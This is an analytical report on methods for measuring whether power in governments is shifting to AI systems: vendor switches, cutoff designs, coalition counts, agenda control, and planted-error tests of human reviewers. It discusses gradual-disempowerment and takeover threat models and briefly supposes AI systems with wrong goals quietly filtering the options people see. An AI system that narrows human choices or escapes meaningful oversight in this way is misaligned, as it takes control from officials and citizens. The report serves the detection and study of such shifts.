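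Moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 among conversations that users had rated. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, but the mix of people who leave ratings may have changed. Users also rated these conversations more favorably than average, so training a chatbot on users' approval could make the problem worse.

This study is more useful than text traces for working out who decides, because it looks at whether users delegated a judgement. In one of its invented examples, a resident who values a threatened forest but is short of time asks a chatbot to write a public comment on a plan to clear it, and the comment doesn't reflect the resident's view. An official reading hundreds of such comments would get a distorted picture of what residents want, even without using a chatbot.

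But the study mostly measures potential effects. A user who asks Claude what to do may ignore the answer, or might have done the same thing anyway. In a few cases there was evidence of an actual effect, because people who had sent messages written by Claude later regretted it and said things like "it wasn't me". The conversations also come from consumer accounts, so they include official work only if officials used those accounts for it.

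Rates for officials could be much higher or lower. Redbox, a chatbot that the British government built for its staff, handled 30,000 messages a week in summer 2025. If an average conversation had five messages, and one in 1,000 conversations involved a serious handover of judgement, that would be six conversations a week. Their importance would depend on who was asking and about what. A government could apply the same method to its own logs, and the results would be far more informative than seven prompts from one minister.

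### Changing the chatbot

Governments also change which chatbot their staff use, and the new one may interpret the same document differently. In *When Federal Agencies Pick AI Vendors, They Are Buying Different Policy Interpretations*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) gave several chatbots the same policy documents and detailed checklist. The chatbots had to divide their attention among five aspects of each policy, including national security, civil rights and competition between companies.

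One document was a Biden administration rule, since revoked, on which countries could get the most powerful American AI systems. ChatGPT and Claude picked out its cybersecurity safeguards and audit requirements as well as its export controls, while Grok treated it almost entirely as an export-control measure. In nearly two-thirds of cases, Grok put more than 70% of the weight on a single aspect. The difference between the chatbots also held across 91 model policies and 883 further documents, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one document.

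Carvão and colleagues conclude that changing an agency's AI vendor may also change what the system identifies, plays down or misses. Their evidence supports that, but no officials took part in the study, so it doesn't show that officials would then read a policy differently. An official who knows a rule well might spot what Grok left out.

A real change of vendor could show whether officials' reading of documents changes with the chatbot. This would be a natural experiment, in which an event outside the researchers' control changes the advice officials receive while the officials, their legal powers and the kind of documents they handle stay the same. In a hypothetical case, one department changes its chatbot and another keeps the old one. Researchers would run both chatbots on the same documents, find where the answers differ, and check whether officials' briefings change in the same direction.

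| | Before the switch | After the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Documents for which the first department's chatbot mentions audit rules | 60% | 25% |
| Briefings in which that department's officials mention them | 50% | 35% |
| Briefings in which the other department's officials mention them | 48% | 46% |

Mentions of audit rules fell by 15 points in the first department's briefings and by 2 in the other's, so the switch accounts for a fall of 13 points. The chatbot's own mentions fell by 35 points. Dividing 13 by 35 gives 0.37, which means that for every 100 documents where the chatbot stopped mentioning audit rules, officials stopped mentioning them in about 37. The figure would be 1 if officials copied the chatbot's answer every time, and 0 if they used it only for spelling, however often. Researchers can't measure this from an outage, because an outage removes the chatbot's help without changing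 its advice.

The United Kingdom may already have suitable cases. By October 2025 the government was winding down Redbox, partly because Microsoft's Copilot Chat had become free for many departments. The Cabinet Office has been moving to Google's Gemini, and the Ministry of Justice arranged for 2,500 civil servants to use ChatGPT. The comparison needs departments that chose their chatbot for reasons other than its views on policy, and those that chose one because it was free probably did.

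These switches have drawbacks, however. Redbox ran on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so a move from Redbox to ChatGPT may have changed the answers very little. A new product can also change how many officials use a chatbot and for which tasks, which would affect briefings even if both chatbots gave identical answers. Some staff may keep using a preferred chatbot on their own phones. Researchers would need usage figures from both departments and the dates when each group of staff got access.

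Researchers would also need documents that contain officials' reasons. In the United States, agencies must publicly explain the reasoning behind the regulations they write. *Notice & Comment*, a blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, says that SweetREX, an AI system used by the federal government, runs mainly on Gemini. It argues that this makes the duty to explain harder to meet, because an agency is unlikely to know fully how a contractor trained its model. If the government replaced Gemini in such a system, researchers could compare the published reasons before and after.

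Updating a chatbot can have the same effect as changing vendors. Carvão and colleagues warn that a new version may interpret policies differently, and they want agencies to record which model and version they used and how they prompted it. Without those records, outside researchers wouldn't know on which day to look for a change in outcomes.

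## Which of these methods can detect power moving to AI systems

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the main argument for measuring AI's influence on governments. It describes how people could lose control of the economy, culture and the state through many small changes, without a sudden takeover. Governments have a reason to keep their citizens reasonably content because they need them to pay taxes and need some of them to serve as police and soldiers. If AI systems did most of the work, their owners might pay most of the taxes, and the security forces might need few people. Governments would then have less reason to keep citizens content, even if every election took place on schedule.

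*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that scenarios like those in *Gradual Disempowerment* assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A reader who commented on *Gradual Disempowerment* on the forum LessWrong thought power was more likely to end up with a few people, or with AI systems that plainly have the wrong goals, than to slip away from everyone. Measurement would still be useful if either objection is right. If progress stalls, AI's measured influence should level off, and if a few people are gaining power, a well-designed study should trace that power back to them.

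### The designs side by side

The earlier studies differ in what they can show about power. Some, such as those of outages, show only dependence. Others show direction, meaning whose wishes or which advice the outcomes follow. Still others show persistence, meaning that the same party keeps its influence after the rules or the office-holders change.

| Design and example | What it needs | What it can reveal | Do AI systems supply it? |
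|---|---|---|---|
| Decision records (New Haven) | Who proposed, who opposed and who won | Direction, on issues that came up | Only where offices keep prompts and answers |
| Preference regressions (US policy) | Known preferences that differ between groups | Direction | Rarely, because a chatbot's answers can shift with its user |
| Cutoffs (bail scores, close elections) | A line that decides one thing and nothing else | Direction for scores, persistence for elections | Yes for risk scores, seldom for chatbots |
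| Changed settings (ICE) | A dated change in the advice | Direction | Yes, if someone records the version |
| Outages (ChatGPT) | A sudden absence with an unrelated cause | Dependence | Yes |
| Staggered dates (Indonesian mayors) | Terms that end at unrelated times | Persistence | Perhaps, through contracts that expire in different years |
| Family names (the Philippines) | An identity that researchers can trace | Persistence | Loosely, through the vendor or model |
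| Ownership (Maharashtra) | The same rules but different owners | Whether policy varies with the owner | Partly, where offices use different vendors |
| Taxes and force (eastern Congo) | Visible collection or violence | Who rules a place | Only indirectly, through payments and off switches |

The last column gives this report's own judgements, based on these cases. The verdicts on each design below are also this report's, except those with a cited source.

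### Cutoffs, new settings and outages

The cutoff method is easy to apply to any program that turns a score into a recommendation. Chatbots answer in prose, so there is usually no cutoff to compare across, but an office's own rules may create one. Suppose a benefits office lets software settle claims below £1,000 and requires an official to approve anything larger. Claims for £990 and £1,010 should be much alike. If the refusal rate is 20% on one side of the cutoff and 12% on the other, the official's review changes at least 8 decisions in every 100. If the rate is 20% on both sides, officials may agree with the software or may be accepting its decisions without checking them. Claimants who learn of the rule can also distort the comparison by asking for £990.

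Agencies use human review as a legal defence, so it matters whether the review has any effect. In *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, Froude (2026), an analyst at the campaign group Democracy Forward, says the US Department of Homeland Security avoids classifying its AI tools as high-risk by arguing that a person reviews their output. Froude calls this argument a fallacy. According to *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), approval is meaningful only if the person can inspect the evidence and any objections, ask for further checks, and overrule the recommendation or refer it to someone more senior. Otherwise approval risks becoming a formality, and the person may be blamed for results they couldn't control.

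Studying changed settings is the most promising design for chatbots, because the changes alter the advice and leave everything else in place. Vendors update their models often, and officials don't choose the dates. Researchers can compare the old and new versions as they would after a change of vendor, but they have to save the old version's answers in case the vendor withdraws that version.

Researchers can also use outages to study AI systems, but outages measure only dependence. Comparing them over several years is more useful. If an office handles 5% fewer cases during an outage one year and 40% fewer during one three years later, it is losing the ability to work without the system, whoever controls its decisions.

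### What does an AI system favour?

The regressions on US survey data needed groups that wanted different things. To adapt them to AI, researchers would have to know what a system favours, separately from what its user and maker want. They could define this as the option it recommends most often when people ask neutrally, without deciding whether a machine can want anything.

A chatbot's influence is difficult to separate from its user's if the chatbot leans towards the opinion of whoever is asking. Its answers and the official's wishes will then be almost the same, and it will be hard to tell them apart with a regression, as it was with the preferences of median and affluent Americans. Officials could help by writing down a provisional decision before they consult the chatbot. Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher at the US research institute RAND, says in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes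 Over?* (2026) that he similarly sets out his own ideas first because he worries that he will accept whatever the model gives him.

Suppose an official records 200 provisional decisions, and a chatbot then recommends something different in 30 of them. She follows the chatbot in 18. If officials without a chatbot reverse about 4% of their provisional decisions, she would have changed one or two of the 30 anyway, so the advice probably changed about 17. The other 170 decisions, where the chatbot agreed with her, provide almost no evidence about who is in charge.

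A chatbot's influence is hard to separate from its maker's. A company chooses its chatbot's training and standing instructions, so advice in favour of light regulation might reflect the company's interests or the texts the model learned from. Researchers could look for questions on which the company's public lobbying position differs from its chatbot's usual answer. If a government's decisions matched the chatbot's answers on those questions, the company's lobbying couldn't be the explanation. There may be few such questions, though, and a company could want something it doesn't lobby for.

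On the whole, preference regressions carry over badly. The part worth keeping is the rule that only disagreements are informative.

### Vendors are not families

Researchers used surnames to follow Philippine families from one office-holder to the next. The nearest AI equivalent is a model or vendor that advises one minister and then the successor. The comparison is loose because family members usually share interests that outlast any one term in office, whereas a company can replace the model behind a product name several times during one minister's term. A department may also keep a vendor simply because switching is inconvenient.

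Continuity would be better evidence if policy stayed close to a system's recommendations after a minister who agreed with them lost office to one who had campaigned against them. Even then, permanent staff might be responsible. The staggered terms of Suharto's mayors suggest a cleaner test. Departments' contracts with AI vendors end in different years, so researchers could compare departments whose contracts end just after an election with departments that must keep the old vendor for three more years. This works only if the end dates are unrelated to policy, and a government that expects to lose might deliberately sign long contracts.

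A formal title is no better as a guide. Albania has an AI "minister" called Diella, which *Gradual Disempowerment Monthly Roundup* describes as a joint product with Microsoft that runs on OpenAI's models. Power may lie with the prime minister, the officials who configure Diella or the companies that supply it, even though a list of Albania's ministers would suggest that power has moved to a machine.

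### Who can authorise a payment, and who can switch it off

Armed groups in eastern Congo showed that they governed a village by collecting taxes there week after week. AI systems don't collect taxes, but an office can let one approve spending. Researchers could measure how much money leaves a department without a person's approval, and how often human reviewers reject a payment. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* ties authority to particular actions, and suggests that organisations can delegate routine, reversible actions widely while keeping tighter control of those that are costly or hard to undo. A count of payments should make the same distinction, because one automatically approved prison contract matters more than a thousand automatic £10 refunds.

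The counterpart of force is the ability to switch a system off. Someone can have the legal right to do this without the practical ability. A minister may be legally free to cancel the program that calculates pensions but unable to do so because nobody left in the ministry knows how to calculate them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more generally that heavy delegation can reduce people's influence if they become more dependent on the system and lose practical ways to contest or replace it.

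An office could test how much it depends on an AI system by switching the system off for a day and recording which decisions still went out, how late they were and how many were wrong. Staff who know the date will prepare for it, so a planned drill like this will make the office look more capable than a surprise outage would. The drill would also show whose help the office needs to switch the system off. If the office can stop it only by calling the vendor, the vendor holds part of the power.

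### Counting coalitions

In the RAND report *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) propose measures designed for AI. They start from social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach decisions. A decisive coalition is a group that can settle a decision by itself, and a minimal decisive coalition is one that could not do so if any member left. They would track how decisive coalitions are distributed, how small the minimal ones are, and how many of their members are human.

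On a panel of five that decides by majority, any three members can settle a vote, so the ten possible groups of three are the minimal decisive coalitions. If two of the five members are AI systems, nine of the ten coalitions include at least one AI.

| AI members on the panel | Minimal coalitions that include an AI | Minimal coalitions made up only of AIs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 of 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 6 of 10 | 0 |
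| 2 | 9 of 10 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 of 10 | 1 |
| 4 | 10 of 10 | 4 |
| 5 | 10 of 10 | 10 |

The figure of nine out of ten follows from the voting rule alone and isn't evidence of near-total control by AI. On a panel of five people, nine of the ten coalitions also include at least one of any two members. With two AI members, the three humans can still outvote both, and the AIs can't win without a human. Adding a third AI member changes far more, because three AIs can settle a vote by themselves, yet the share of coalitions that include an AI rises only from nine to ten out of ten. The last column of the table is therefore the most important.

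Counting coalitions still improves on counting seats. *Principal Component Analysis and Power Indices* (2026) gives an example with four players, in which the first can win alone and the second and third can win together. The fourth belongs to no minimal winning coalition, so that player's vote never changes the outcome. A count of the people on the panel would still include a human in the fourth player's position.

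Decisions also move between committees. *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* (2025) describes a stricter test for concentrated power, which identifies the smallest coalition that can force the outcome of any vote its members take part in, including subcommittee votes. On the panel of five, three members can carry the full vote, but if one of them sits on a subcommittee with the other two panel members, those two can outvote that member. With equal votes, no group smaller than the whole panel passes this test. The test would become relevant to AI if one system sat on many committees and its vote counted for more than everyone else's combined.

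Moon and Boudreaux also define an end point, at which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. Boudreaux gives RAND three reasons why people might not recover from it: the AI systems would have to agree to hand power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing systems from so many institutions would be costly. A human dictatorship would also meet this condition, so a researcher who found it would still have to check who was in the coalition.

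### What the counts miss

Moon and Boudreaux describe two obvious ways people can lose influence, by leaving the decision-making group or by sharing it with AI members. They also describe a less obvious way, which they call agenda control, in which an AI system shapes which options reach the people who decide.

Suppose a town receives 40 bids for a contract. Software picks three, and a panel of five people votes on those. No majority of the panel can choose any of the other 37 bids. If the software always drops firms founded in the past five years, the town has a policy of excluding new firms, though nobody voted for it. By all the counts, people are still fully in charge, because every minimal coalition is entirely human and its size hasn't changed.

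An analyst could record the software as a member with a veto. Each minimal coalition would then consist of three people and the software, making it three-quarters human. The measure would reflect the software's power, but only because the analyst already knew about the filter and decided to count it.

This is the non-decision that Bachrach and Baratz accused Dahl of overlooking, and RAND quotes Boudreaux calling the AI version "practically invisible" for the same reason. The AI version is easier to study in one respect. If the town keeps all 40 bids, a researcher can see exactly what the software removed, replace the software with a different filter, and check whether the panel picks another winner, whereas researchers in New Haven couldn't list the proposals that somebody had quietly blocked. When the system generates the options, as when a minister asks a chatbot for three ways to reduce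 waiting lists, no full list exists, and researchers would have to build one from other chatbots and from specialists.

Another proposal measures options directly. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, define a person's power by the range of goals the person could attain:

$$I = \log_2 \sum_{g} C_g^{\,2},$$

where $C_g$ is the probability, discounted for delay, that the person would attain goal $g$ if they pursued it. They argue that squaring is a natural choice, since it gives more credit for reliable options than for gambles. An official who can reliably obtain any of eight outcomes has $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits of power. If software narrows the choice to two, she has 1 bit, although her legal authority is the same.

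Heitzig and Potham designed the formula as a goal for AI systems to pursue, not as a tool for auditing governments, and using it requires a model of what people would do and what would result. The measured loss is the same whether the software removed six good options or six illegal ones, so a fall from 3 bits to 1 is a reason to check which options disappeared.

### Testing the overseer

The simplest measures of AI's influence count how many people use it. In *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, the AI researcher David Krueger, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, objects that such figures don't separate uses that give people power from uses that take it away. If everyone has AI write all their code, they haven't necessarily lost power in an important sense, and many will see it as valuable work done for them.

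Loss of skill has the same ambiguity. Sharma and colleagues, who studied Claude conversations, don't count someone as worse off for forgetting how to navigate by the stars if they have a GPS receiver. In their view, losing a skill matters only if the person needed it to see the world accurately or act on their own values. They don't treat deference as harmful in itself either, since people often have good reasons to follow advice.

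Acceptance rates are more relevant, and *Measuring What Matters* (2025) lists them as a sign that users may rely too heavily on an AI system's output. But an acceptance rate is one minus the override rate, and ICE's records showed how little an override rate can mean. Acceptance depends on the office's rules as well as on what people think of the advice. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) compares two workplaces where a system makes the same recommendations. In one, staff can question the recommendations and a manager decides whether to adopt them. In the other, the recommendations become default assignments that employees must justify overriding. Acceptance will probably be higher in the second workplace, even if everyone there trusts the system less.

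Krueger suggests supplementing adoption figures with interviews, asking people whether they feel disempowered, and testing how well they can predict what a system will do. He also proposes directly testing people who are supposed to check an AI's decisions by sending them examples they should flag and seeing whether they do. This is a small version of the ICE edit because it makes the advice wrong without changing the reviewer's job.

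Suppose an office plants 50 wrong recommendations among 950 ordinary ones, and two reviewers each check all 1,000.

| | Planted errors flagged | Ordinary cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer | 40 of 50 (80%) | 19 of 950 (2%) |
| Second reviewer | 5 of 50 (10%) | 95 of 950 (10%) |

The second reviewer overrides the system in 100 cases and the first in 59, so the second would look more independent in an ordinary report. But she flags planted errors no more often than ordinary cases, so she would do as well picking a tenth of the cases at random. The first reviewer almost always agrees with the system but is the one who is checking it. The office has to intercept the planted cases before they affect anyone, and it shouldn't tell reviewers when the test is running.

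One reader of Krueger's post objected that the test will mostly catch failures that are easy to anticipate, and that it ignores institutional incentives. A reviewer may notice an error and say nothing for fear of liability, or report it to an office that takes months to respond. The test could cover some of this if it ran until somebody corrected the error instead of stopping when the reviewer flagged it.

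Planted errors also test only whether reviewers catch mistakes in what they are shown. To probe agenda control, an office could remove a strong bid from the shortlist and see whether anyone asks for it. Few people would, and how rarely they ask is a fair measure of how much the shortlist determines the outcome.

One of RAND's recommendations, from Moon and Boudreaux, is that policymakers consider minimum numbers of humans in decisive coalitions for areas such as warfare and critical infrastructure. An office could meet any such minimum with people who approve everything. Boudreaux says RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess how new models affect human decision-making. An audit that counted the humans and also tested whether they caught planted errors would be much harder to satisfy in name only.

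### Dashboards of AI influence

Several groups already publish regularly updated figures. The website *Tracking AI Influence* collects indicators of AI's role in the economy, culture and other social systems, and links them explicitly to gradual disempowerment. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Introducing the Global Pulse Indicators* describes surveys every two months on how much people trust AI, whether they turn to it for personal advice and whether AI agents act for them without oversight. These figures are useful for spotting trends, including slow changes that a one-off study would miss. But they mostly measure use and trust, so Krueger's objection applies to them.

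An index that combines many indicators into one number can also rise when some of them fall. Bureau of AI's *The AI Overlord Index, November 2026* (2026) put AI at 40.5 out of 100, up 0.8 points in a month, and projected that human control would end in December 2031. Its scores for what AI does on its own and for money and computing power rose, while its score for how much people lean on AI fell slightly, from 24.9 to 24.8. The projected date moved a month later even though the index rose, because it rose more slowly than before. The calculation doesn't test whether any decision would have gone differently without AI.

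Missing data can also distort comparisons between countries. *AI-Amplified Democratic Backsliding*, a country index, leaves an indicator out of a country's score when it has no figure for it, so as not to penalise countries for gaps in the data. For example, a country with scores of 20, 40 and 90, where higher means more risk, would average 50 if it reported all three. If it kept the third secret, it would average 30 and look safer. The index also includes ordinary measures of democracy, so that the same AI capability counts as more dangerous in an authoritarian state. That may well be right, but it means that a high score partly reflects the regime.

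### Slow change, no comparison group and the owner behind the system

Most of the reliable research designs depend on a sudden change, but much of AI's influence may grow gradually. If officials followed a chatbot's advice in 30% of disputed cases this year, and that share rose by 2 percentage points a year, it would reach 70% after 20 years. A regression discontinuity or an event study could not detect this shift because there would be no abrupt change to measure.

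Researchers can get round this by repeating a small experiment on a schedule. They could plant errors every six months, or withhold the advice at random in one case out of ten, and plot the results. Each round has its own comparison, so the trend shows how control is changing without researchers having to spot a jump in policy. Boudreaux similarly tells RAND that the trajectory matters most, because each decision to delegate may be sensible on its own. Repeated experiments require offices to cooperate for years, and outsiders will rarely have the access to run them.

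The lack of an untouched comparison group is a worse problem, because it gets harder to fix with time. Difference-in-differences requires a comparison office that doesn't use the system. Suppose a chatbot lowers approvals by 10 points in the office that adopts it, but staff in the comparison office use chatbots on their own phones, which lowers approvals there by 6. The estimated drop would be 4 points instead of 10, and it would be zero if both offices relied on chatbots equally. Even an office that banned chatbots would receive reports and letters that other people had written with their help.

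Researchers can preserve some comparisons if they act now to keep old case files, past decisions, and answers from models that companies will later withdraw. A government could also leave a few randomly chosen offices without AI advice, but the people those offices serve would have to accept any resulting disadvantage. Kulveit and colleagues see the same difficulty in finding a comparison at the global scale, where there is no external reference point. If every country changes in the same way at the same time, no country remains as a comparison for what would have happened otherwise.

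The third difficulty is that a system's influence may belong to somebody else. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) argues that people may defer to AI systems they consider competent, which creates hierarchies not set out in any rule. It adds that these systems can also hide who is in control, because providers may keep more influence than the public knows while operators take a disproportionate share of the blame. Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* raises the same concern about the AI that governments buy for public services, and complains that these systems are often black boxes. *The AI Power Disparity Index* proposes to track power among the companies and others who shape AI, not the influence of the systems themselves.

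None of the designs in the table can distinguish, from outcomes alone, power moving to an AI system from power moving to the people who control it. Suppose a vendor instructs its chatbot to recommend longer contracts, and procurement officers start signing them. The vendor has gained power, as ICE's managers did when they edited their software. If the chatbot instead begins to recommend longer contracts after a routine update, and nobody at the company intended it, the officers' decisions change just as much and an outside researcher sees identical records.

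To tell these cases apart, an auditor would need the vendor's instructions to the chatbot and its tests of each version. The auditor could also ask the vendor to remove the tendency. If the vendor can do so within days, it controls the advice, whether or not it meant to use that control. If it tries and the recommendations keep coming back, the vendor doesn't meaningfully control the influence, and the officers who rely on the chatbot can't remove it by complaining to the vendor.
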